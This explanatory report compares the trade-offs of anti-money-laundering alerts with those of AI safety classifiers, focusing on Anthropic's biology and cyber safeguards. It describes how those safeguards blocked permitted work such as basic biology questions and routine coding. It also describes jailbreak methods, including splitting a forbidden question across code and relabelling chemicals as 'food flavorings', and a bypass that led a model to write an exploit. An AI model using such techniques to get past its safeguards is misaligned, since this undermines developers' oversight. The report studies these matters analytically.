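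People in the industry often say that 90% to 95% of alerts are "false positives". The survey seems to support this, since 96% of its alerts didn't lead to a report. Because laundering is rare, most alerts would be false even if banks flagged only a small share of lawful payments. An alert also counts as false whenever bank staff close it, and no one routinely checks their decisions. The figure doesn't describe the reports, which have already passed this review.

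Reports also take time to prepare. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours for each, but a Bank Policy Institute survey found an average of 21.41 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The institute has an interest in a high figure, but if its figure is right and 4% of reports lead to further enquiries, banks spend about 535 hours for each report that investigators follow up. A bank's staff would think this excessive if the enquiry led nowhere but worthwhile if it exposed a trafficking network. The review *Money Laundering* (2006) found only anecdotal evidence of how the whole system affects laundering methods or offenders' willingness to commit crimes, and nobody can calculate the best threshold without better evidence.

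### Closed accounts

Some customers have lawful payment patterns that resemble laundering. A migrant may send most of each wage to relatives abroad. A remittance firm collects many such payments, often in cash, and transfers them together. A charity may pay suppliers in a war zone. Their banks have to keep checking and explaining these payments, which can easily cost more than a small account earns. A bank can avoid both the work and the risk of a fine by closing the account, a practice known as de-risking.

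Surveys suggest that remittance firms and charities often lose banking services or have their transfers delayed. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, 28% of the remittance firms that responded said they could no longer get banking services. Firms with problems may have been more willing to answer, so the true share could be lower. In 2017, the Charity & Security Network, which represents nonprofit organisations, reported that two thirds of US charities working abroad had difficulties with their banks. Delayed transfers were much more common than closed accounts, but a delay can be serious when a charity is trying to deliver food or medicine.

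These surveys can't show how many closures result from over-reporting. A bank may close an account because it suspects the customer of a crime, because the account loses money, or because a regulator considers the whole line of business risky. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor, though the cost of complying with anti-laundering rules affects profitability. Closing accounts can make detection harder if customers turn to informal channels that keep few records.

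Lower fines for unreported cases might therefore help these customers less than Takáts's model suggests. A reporting fee could harm them, because a bank that expects to report a remittance firm every few months would have another reason to close the firm's account.

### When weak reports add up

Authorities argue that a report can be valuable even if it leads to nothing at first. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* (2024) describes reports as a vital source of intelligence on many kinds of crime and says they have started or informed police operations. A report from one bank may be of little use until a second bank reports the same person or the police arrest that person's business partner.

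In the earlier example, a single report on a high signal means an 8.3% chance of laundering. If three banks report the same customer independently, the chance rises to 88%. But repeated reports are this informative only if banks are selective. If banks lowered their thresholds so far that a launderer was only twice as likely to be reported as a lawful customer, three reports would mean a chance of about 7.5%. If they reported everyone, the chance would stay at 1% regardless of the number of reports.

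It is also hard to guarantee that reports from different banks are independent. A charity that sends money to a war zone will look unusual to every bank it uses. All of them may report it for the same innocent reason, in which case three reports are little more evidence of money laundering than one.

Over-reporting does less harm when investigators already have a suspect and search the reports for that person's name. They may find an unknown account or a link to another company, and even a report about a lawful payment can reveal such a link. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that more than 70% of the personnel it surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used reports from financial institutions in their investigations. That estimate is consistent with the 4% follow-up rate, because many investigators can each use a few reports while most reports go unused.

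The best evidence of direct results in the UK comes from reports in which a bank that suspects a payment asks the authorities, before proceeding, for a defence against a later charge of money laundering. The authorities denied suspects a record £382.6 million in 2024–25 by refusing such requests. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) counts 57,666 of these requests, fewer than 7% of all reports. The amount denied is therefore little evidence of the value of the other 93%.

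### Attempts to reduce needless reports

US regulators have tried to reduce low-value reporting. In October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators issued *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. FinCEN said the aim was to stop institutions from spending resources on work that doesn't give law enforcement the information it needs.

Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that, under one of FinCEN's answers, a bank doesn't have to report transactions merely because they are close to $10,000. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect unlawful activity. A shop with weekly takings of $9,500 should therefore benefit if its bank has no other reason for suspicion. According to RegAlert (2025), banks also don't have to separately review whether reported activity has continued, or document each decision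 not to report.

These answers clarify existing law without changing it, and a cautious bank may keep filing as before. Many banks had routinely filed a new report on the same customer about every 90 days. American Banker's *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships*, an opinion article, argues that these repeat reports protected banks by letting them show that they knew about a risk while keeping the customer. If so, a bank that loses this protection might investigate more carefully or close the account.

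A proposed rule of April 10, 2026 deals more directly with the fear of punishment. Supervisors would ask whether a bank has a well-designed programme and carries it out in all material respects, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. FinCEN acknowledges in the proposal that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. If supervisors applied this in practice, a single missed case would be less likely to lead to a penalty, which would have much the same effect as the lower fines Takáts recommended.

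The government has also delayed the date when certain investment advisers must start reporting, from January 2026 to January 1, 2028 (Bolter, 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs*).

The proposed rule would have banks direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and less to lower-risk ones. This could reduce the total number of false alarms. But if banks continue to treat all remittance firms and charities as high-risk, it could also increase the share of false alarms that falls on those customers.

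## Biology questions put to AI models

Much of biology is dual use, meaning the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives two examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the microbe it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A person who asks an AI model how to grow a virus may therefore be a vaccine researcher or, very rarely, someone planning an attack. The attacker can also claim to be doing vaccine research.

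AI developers screen biology questions with classifiers, automated systems that sort requests into allowed and flagged. Anthropic deliberately made the classifier for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, so sensitive that it flagged almost every question about biology.

### How the classifiers work

Developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are wordings that get around this training. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Someone without expertise would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions to make a weapon, and a jailbreak that works only once doesn't provide them.

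Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a defence that runs alongside the model:

1. Staff write a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. It forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training writes example questions and answers for the topics on the list. Software then translates and rephrases them and adds known jailbreaks, so that the examples cover many ways of asking for the same thing.
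3. The researchers train one classifier on requests and another on answers. They include harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms.
4. When someone uses the model, the first classifier checks the request and the second checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. It stops the answer if this estimate passes a threshold.

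Checking after every token creates many opportunities for a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of causing one, the classifier would stop about 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers. A later version reduces this risk by training one of its detectors on the average score of several consecutive tokens, so a single odd word matters less.

### From 44% of traffic to 0.05%

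Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to get answers to ten dangerous questions. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, because the researchers had prioritized resistance to attacks when setting its thresholds.

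They then lengthened the list of harmless topics, made the training examples more varied and reset the thresholds. Under the same weapons rules, the false-alarm rate fell to about 1.74%, and the new version also stopped more of the recorded attacks. A better classifier could provide the same protection with far fewer false alarms, at least against those attacks, but nobody had yet tried to find new attacks on the new version.

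| Version | Weapons covered | Effect on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | About 44% refused |
| Improved, 2025 | Same | About 1.74% false alarms |
| Improved, 2025 | Chemical only | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
| New design, 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 0.05% flagged |

These figures aren't strictly comparable. The third is an increase over the refusals the model already made, while the fourth comes from a trial in which the classifier ran in the background without blocking anything. The third also represents only about 19 of 5,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues note that the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

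Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced the new design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found that attackers could exploit the separation between the two checks. In one attack, the user scattered pieces of a forbidden question through computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. In another, the user told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer.

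The researchers therefore replaced the pair with one classifier that checks the answer together with the request. They set the old and new systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, then paid people to attack both. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, which is less than half the rate. Two is too few for a precise comparison, but the result suggests that the extra context let the classifier catch more attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

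Cunningham and colleagues also used a lightweight classifier to choose which conversations a more accurate classifier should check. In one version, it passed on about 10% of traffic. Refusing that much traffic would be intolerable, but a false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check. The final version flagged 0.05% of traffic, and in 1,700 hours of attacks nobody found a jailbreak that got all eight test questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

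### Fable 5 and its safety margin

In 2025, Anthropic aimed its classifiers at only the most harmful misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic took a different approach with Fable 5, which it launched on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to selected organisations.

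In the launch post, Anthropic said it no longer trusted a narrow block because it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. Gene therapies use such shells to deliver genes, but the ability to predict how they assemble could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

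Anthropic divides requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual use, very probably harmless, and clearly harmless. At launch, the classifier blocked the first two groups and much of the third. Anthropic blocks these probably harmless requests on purpose and calls them the safety margin. A wide safety margin is equivalent to a low threshold in the million-event example, and the operator knows that nearly all the extra alarms will be false.

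When a request triggered the classifier, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered as a fallback. A false alarm therefore does less harm than a refusal would, which justifies a lower threshold, but how much less depends on the user. Someone who wants to know what a protein does loses almost nothing, because the weaker model can explain it too, while a scientist designing a new protein may lose the capability that made Fable 5 worth using. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 made parts of its own staff's drug-design work about ten times faster, and that its scientists preferred the model's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time.

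### What an average of under 5% can hide

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a fallback. That figure combines the safeguards for biology, chemistry, hacking and attempts to copy the model.

In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux, an anonymous biologist complains that Anthropic's safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that a journalist triggered a fallback the day after launch by asking "What is protein?" Anthropic later promised more help with clinical tasks, which suggests that doctors and nurses had also been blocked.

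These reports are compatible with Anthropic's figure. Suppose that professional biologists account for 200 of 10,000 sessions, and that a fallback occurs in 90% of their sessions and 2% of everyone else's. That makes 180 biologists' sessions and 196 others with a fallback, a total of 376, or 3.8% of all sessions. Anthropic could truthfully say that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, even though 90% of biologists' sessions had one.

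The average can also improve because these biologists, whose higher rate it hides, stop using the model. If half of them did, the overall rate would fall from 3.8% to 2.9% without any change to the classifier.

The biologist also suspected that a history of interest in biology could cause later questions to be blocked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for the later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, makes this plausible. According to the page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of the user. A request that caused one fallback can cause another if it remains in the conversation. A biologist's ordinary files might therefore trigger a fallback even when the question has nothing to do with biology.

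Some of these false alarms are hard to justify, however much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Explaining what a protein is tells an attacker nothing that isn't in a school textbook, so blocking the question prevents no harm. Anthropic evidently found a way to allow the question, since Fable 5 was answering it normally by the time Understanding AI published its article that week.

### The August update

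On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. Its staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or help with coursework.

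The classifier continued to block questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Opus 5 now answered them instead. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The gains may therefore have gone mostly to people outside research. If 12 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch came from professional research and the update prevented none of them, those 12 would be among the 15 that remained, and researchers' share would have risen from 12% to 80%.

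Anthropic's count of false positives would not show this burden on legitimate researchers. Anthropic calls a block a false positive when the request is outside the topics the classifier is supposed to cover. A vaccine researcher's question about virology is inside those topics, so blocking it counts as a correct decision. The help page says that, as of September 2026, biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. That may be true by Anthropic's definition even if the classifier blocks virologists' legitimate work.

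The August post gives no miss rate. Anthropic says only that it checked that the new classifier would still generally respond to harmful and dual-use requests. It says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, but it also describes moving the boundary to allow more requests. Without the share of dangerous requests caught before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from better discrimination and how much from accepting more misses.

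The update also doesn't prove the original setting was a mistake. Anthropic says its alternative in June was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Most users had little interest in biology and benefited from the earlier release.

### Scientists whose aims nobody could establish

In September, Anthropic published five cases of biological research that it considered potentially dangerous. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the people involved were working scientists and adds, "We do not assert that they intended harm". None of them used Fable or Mythos models.

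| Research | Possible benefit | Possible harm | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that help the chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity | Vaccines and treatments | A more dangerous virus | Blocked the grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Early warning of a pandemic strain | A strain that spreads between people | Confined the work to two weaker models |
| How pox viruses disable the immune response | Weakened viruses | More harmful viruses | Allowed Opus 5 to draft a grant application in about an hour |
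| A collection of venom molecules, with software to improve them | Painkillers and antidepressants | Paralysing agents | Allowed most of the work |
| Redesign of several toxins | New medicines | New toxic agents | Allowed most of the work |

Assessing the chikungunya request depended heavily on information outside it. The application described civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in their region, so they reached Claude through a platform that hid its users' location. These facts add to the suspicion but aren't conclusive. Any scientist in such a region would have to evade the same restriction to use Claude, whatever the research was for.

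Even the scientists doing the work may not know its purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

Anthropic investigated these cases and still couldn't say whether it had found an attack or a false alarm, whereas bank investigators can sometimes trace a payment and establish that it was lawful. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but in the last two cases the reason it gave was that the users had evaded regional limits. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld names partly because it was uncertain of the scientists' aims. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary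 civilian science.

The last three projects in the table passed the classifiers because Anthropic had designed those classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons. The wider block on Fable 5 covers virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it would probably have stopped all three, but it would also have stopped anyone developing a painkiller from venom.

Blocking a request doesn't necessarily stop the research. The platform in the chikungunya case began sending sensitive questions to a competitor's model. After Anthropic banned its accounts, the operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit the project's research documents. The bird flu researcher spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with the weaker models, although Anthropic judges that they provided mostly clerical help. If an attacker can get the same answer elsewhere, catching the request prevents less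 harm, and the threshold should be higher.

### Whether the wide block was worth it

The case for the block starts with the difference in harm between a false alarm and a missed attack. A biologist who gets a weaker answer loses some time, and Anthropic can refine the classifier later, but nobody can undo a pandemic caused by a weapon. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help, and the company cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes.

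Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models already available in 2025 increased the risk from biological weapons, and that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that 70% of the more than 100 national security experts surveyed thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or would do so within two to three years. Because the survey measured opinion, it doesn't show how many attacks a classifier would prevent.

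As a rough calculation, suppose that one biology request in ten million is malicious, that a fallback costs a legitimate user $1 on average, and that a pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage. Blocking all ten million requests costs about $10 million, which is worthwhile if answering the malicious one would raise the chance of a pandemic by more than one in a million. If the increase is one in 100,000, the expected savings are ten times the cost, and if it is one in ten million, they are a tenth of the cost. Nobody has measured this probability, and an average fallback would cost far more than $1 if most of the blocked users were drug researchers.

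Critics of the block dispute the evidence for the risk. The anonymous biologist, writing while Fable 5 was offline because of a US export-control order, objects that outsiders can't inspect the tests Anthropic uses to justify its restrictions. One is a multiple-choice exam in virology, and the biologist doubts that a good score on it is much evidence of the ability to make a weapon. Anthropic had published a different biology test, and the biologist claims to have found several errors in it within an hour. One question was about which human organ a set of data came from, but the genes came from a mouse. The biologist concedes that some of these criticisms may be wrong. Errors in one test don't show that the unpublished ones are bad, but they make it harder to accept those tests on trust.

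*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological risk for the later Mythos 5.1, makes a similar complaint. It says the findings rely largely on subjective evidence and that Anthropic has disclosed no independent assessment of these risks, although the company gave outside groups a version of the model to review for other dangers. The September cases didn't settle the argument, and Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* notes that they met some scepticism. Independent testing could show that the danger is smaller or larger than Anthropic thinks.

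The biologist also argues that progress in biology depends on slow experiments, so extra intelligence alone won't produce sudden leaps in medicine or weapons. This weakens both the case for the block and the claim that it causes many deaths, because researchers who have to use a weaker model lose less if experiments are the bottleneck. Yet the biologist expects advanced models to have the potential to save millions of lives. Models that could help drug developers that much would probably also be useful to a state weapons programme with its own laboratories.

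The critics have a stronger argument about the professional researchers who remain blocked. Refining the classifier doesn't help these researchers, because their requests are dual use. Despite the promise to block first and refine later, they have to wait for some other form of access.

### Access for vetted scientists

Anthropic concluded from the September cases that a classifier can't both permit beneficial dual-use research and prevent harmful research, because it can't reliably identify a user's intent. Anthropic's answer is vetted access, which means looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. It had done this on a small scale in 2025, exempting some users from its classifiers after examining their organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with its policies.

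For Fable 5, Anthropic first planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers while keeping those against hacking. The plan became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which was still invitation-only in early September 2026, according to a summary by the vendor IntuitionLabs. Organisations that do legitimate life-science research can now apply. Those approved can use Claude's most capable models for internal research and development, with safeguards that permit more biology.

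By late 2026, the programme included Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. That may deter drug companies with trade secrets, so Anthropic is developing a system that would run the monitoring on data stored on the customer's own computers.

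The block still applies to everyone else and now covers more models. Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to those on Fable 5. Dual-use requests to Opus 5.5 therefore fall back to Opus 5.

Vetting improves the trade-off because it gives the operator information that isn't in the request. Suppose it turns away 99% of malicious applicants and 10% of legitimate ones. The odds that a given request is malicious then fall to about a ninetieth of what they were, which makes a much higher threshold reasonable. But if half the malicious applicants work at credible institutions and pass the checks, the odds fall by less than half. The September cases suggest this is a real problem, since the people involved were working scientists and at least one had a credible institution behind the work.

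Vetting also shifts false alarms onto legitimate scientists who can't qualify. A researcher who doesn't belong to a recognised organisation, or who is in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, has to use a weaker model even if the work is harmless.

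## Hacking-related questions put to AI models

Anthropic made Fable 5's biology classifier less sensitive two months after the model's launch. The company had already made the model's hacking classifier more sensitive because researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass it.

Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, finds and exploits software vulnerabilities (flaws that let someone misuse a program) better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5's cyber classifiers a wider safety margin than those of any earlier model. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said that internal and external testers had attacked the safeguards for 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

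### Eighteen days offline

Within days of the launch on June 9, 2026, the Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past these safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, wrote code showing how to exploit it.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic about the finding. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they asked him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter imposing export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence to offer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national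 in the United States, including its own employees. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how much more often.

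This sequence shows a real operator making its detector more sensitive within three weeks of an embarrassing miss, which the experiments on hindsight and blame do not show.

The bypass may not fully explain the government's reaction. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials also suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security was the real motive for the controls. These other motives could explain the forceful reaction, but the classifier Anthropic built in response targeted Amazon's technique.

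### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic says the bypass exposed nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. The company gave the same tasks to other models, and many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique only got requests past the classifier if they fell in its safety margin, where it blocks requests that are probably harmless.

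Officials thought the risk was serious. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it. He accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official says Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release, and a source close to the company denies that it refused to fix the jailbreak. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

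Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, which might also have worked on code whose flaws only Fable 5 could find. However, none of the officials' statements describes an attack that the bypass enabled and weaker models couldn't have helped with. Nearly 80 security experts and executives supported Anthropic in an open letter, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. They wrote that its models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws, and that the controls had taken the best tools away from defenders.

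In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), another official argues that the model should stay locked down until the government has strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. A missed attack does more harm before defenders have repaired their systems, so the best threshold may be low at first and rise later.

If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the new classifier prevents almost no harm and gives programmers extra false alarms. The classifier could still have been the best choice for the company, because getting its leading model back on the market mattered much more to it than those false alarms. The government's reaction had made a miss worse for Anthropic without changing the harm the miss could do, much as a large fine does for a bank.

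If the officials are right, a filter for one technique looks like a weak remedy, since attackers can search for another. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about the classifiers in general, but if the old safeguards were already that strong, the need to withdraw the model is harder to explain.

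Press accounts said officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. The Decoder points out that there is no known way to build them. An operator who must never miss an attack has to flag every request that could be part of one, which in security would include much of ordinary programming.

### The same request with and without permission

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the rules its cyber classifiers are meant to follow. They divide requests into four categories:

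| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
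| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, reading logs, analysing malware | Allow, though some false positives will occur |

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques. It blocks them because they help attackers far more than defenders.

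The second category is the hardest. In a penetration test, a company pays someone to break into its systems and report how they did it. The tester may steal a password, gain an administrator's powers and move from machine to machine, as a real intruder would. Only the tester has the company's permission, but both may send an AI model the same request, and an intruder can falsely claim to have permission.

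A classifier given only the request can't distinguish the tester from the intruder, because their requests have the same wording. More training examples wouldn't change this. As in the million-event example, where attackers perfectly imitated rare legitimate work, any threshold would either block everyone or allow everyone.

Requests to find vulnerabilities are also hard to classify because the boundary between the second and third categories depends on what other models can do, and it moves as those models improve. A classifier that Anthropic trained in June could be too strict by December even if the requests stayed the same.

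### Deciding which jailbreaks matter

Developers and officials had no agreed way to say how dangerous a jailbreak was. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the export controls, arguing that the government acted without formal tests or an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

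1. How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
2. How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
3. How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
4. How easily can attackers find out about it?

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the answer to the first question is "no further", the scoring stops at CJS-0, however easy the technique is to find and use. Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

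Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but one that lets a model find it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration exploit, Amazon's bypass would presumably also score zero, and Anthropic would have had no need to respond urgently. Officials who believed the bypass unlocked Fable 5's full abilities would score it much higher. Using the scale wouldn't have settled the dispute, but it would have given both sides a question they could test by running the same tasks on other models.

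The draft still leans towards greater sensitivity. Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's level above the calculated score, for example when a fix will take a long time, but can never lower it. None of the four questions covers how many harmless requests a fix would block, so a developer who follows the scale could respond to a moderately serious jailbreak with a filter that does more harm than the jailbreak would.

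### Sixty per cent fewer false positives

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the company's claim that changes to the cyber safeguards reduced false positives by 60%. Digital Pakistan describes this as a reduction per session.

Anthropic had also changed what it allowed. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, although exploit writing and penetration testing remain restricted. This change could reduce false positives without making the classifier any better at telling attackers from defenders. Suppose 60 of every 100 harmless requests blocked under the old rules were debugging or code reviews that the classifier mistook for vulnerability searches. Allowing those searches would let all 60 through and reduce false positives by 60%.

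The claim may also leave out some of the benefit to defenders. Anthropic defined false positives narrowly, so blocking a defender's search for a difficult vulnerability counted as a correct decision. Allowing that search helps the defender but doesn't reduce the number of false positives.

As with the biology update, only a comparison of false alarms at the same catch rate, on requests labelled by the same rules, would show whether the classifier got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The July classifier flagged more harmless requests than the one at launch, so a comparison with July would count undoing that increase as an improvement. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch but still triggers more readily than Opus 5.

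The new rule is also evidence about whether the July classifier was too sensitive. Much of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June was find vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 now appears to let anyone find them in source code, even though Anthropic considers it better at hacking than Fable 5. This suggests that the original behaviour was never very dangerous, but doesn't prove it, because other models may have caught up and defenders had two more months to repair their software.

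### Safeguards that users can't see

Fable 5 also limits help with developing advanced AI models. One critic argues in Fortune (2026) that concentrating these capabilities in a few hands slows scientific and technological progress.

A developer can tell users when such a limit has changed an answer, or silently give them a worse one. TechDefused quotes Anthropic as promising openness: "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why."

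Telling users that a request was blocked can lead to more false positives, because they can reword it and try again. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of malicious requests and an attacker gets eight tries. If each try has an independent 10% chance of success, the attacker has a 57% chance of getting through at least once. To cut that to 10%, the classifier would have to catch 98.7% of malicious requests. In the million-event example, moving the threshold that far would raise false alarms from about 3,900 to 39,000. Real attempts aren't independent, so the increase might be smaller, but the attackers in Canale's simulation did much better when they could see the verdict and try again.

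A researcher who doesn't know that a safeguard has weakened an answer may rely on that answer instead of switching to another model. They also can't report the mistake, so the developer may never learn how many false alarms there are. Each false alarm may therefore do more harm when the safeguard is hidden, even if there are fewer of them.

Few people ask a model for help with building advanced AI, so this safeguard can interrupt much of an AI researcher's work while affecting only a tiny share of traffic. The cyber and biology classifiers cover different topics and have different thresholds, so that share is no guide to how often they trigger.

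### Televisions and crash reports

OpenAI has also restricted hacking requests. In January 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would first restrict its products to stop criminals from using its coding models, then move towards helping people fix vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. The following month, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot programme that gives participants especially capable models for defensive work. OpenAI backed the programme with $10 million in credits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI*.

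In late October and November, users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models complained about blocks on reverse engineering, which means taking a finished product apart to learn how it works. People do this to repair old devices or remove advertising from a television, and also to find weaknesses they can attack. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports one person's claim that OpenAI banned their account for breaking its cyber abuse rules, after they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to examine Samsung televisions.

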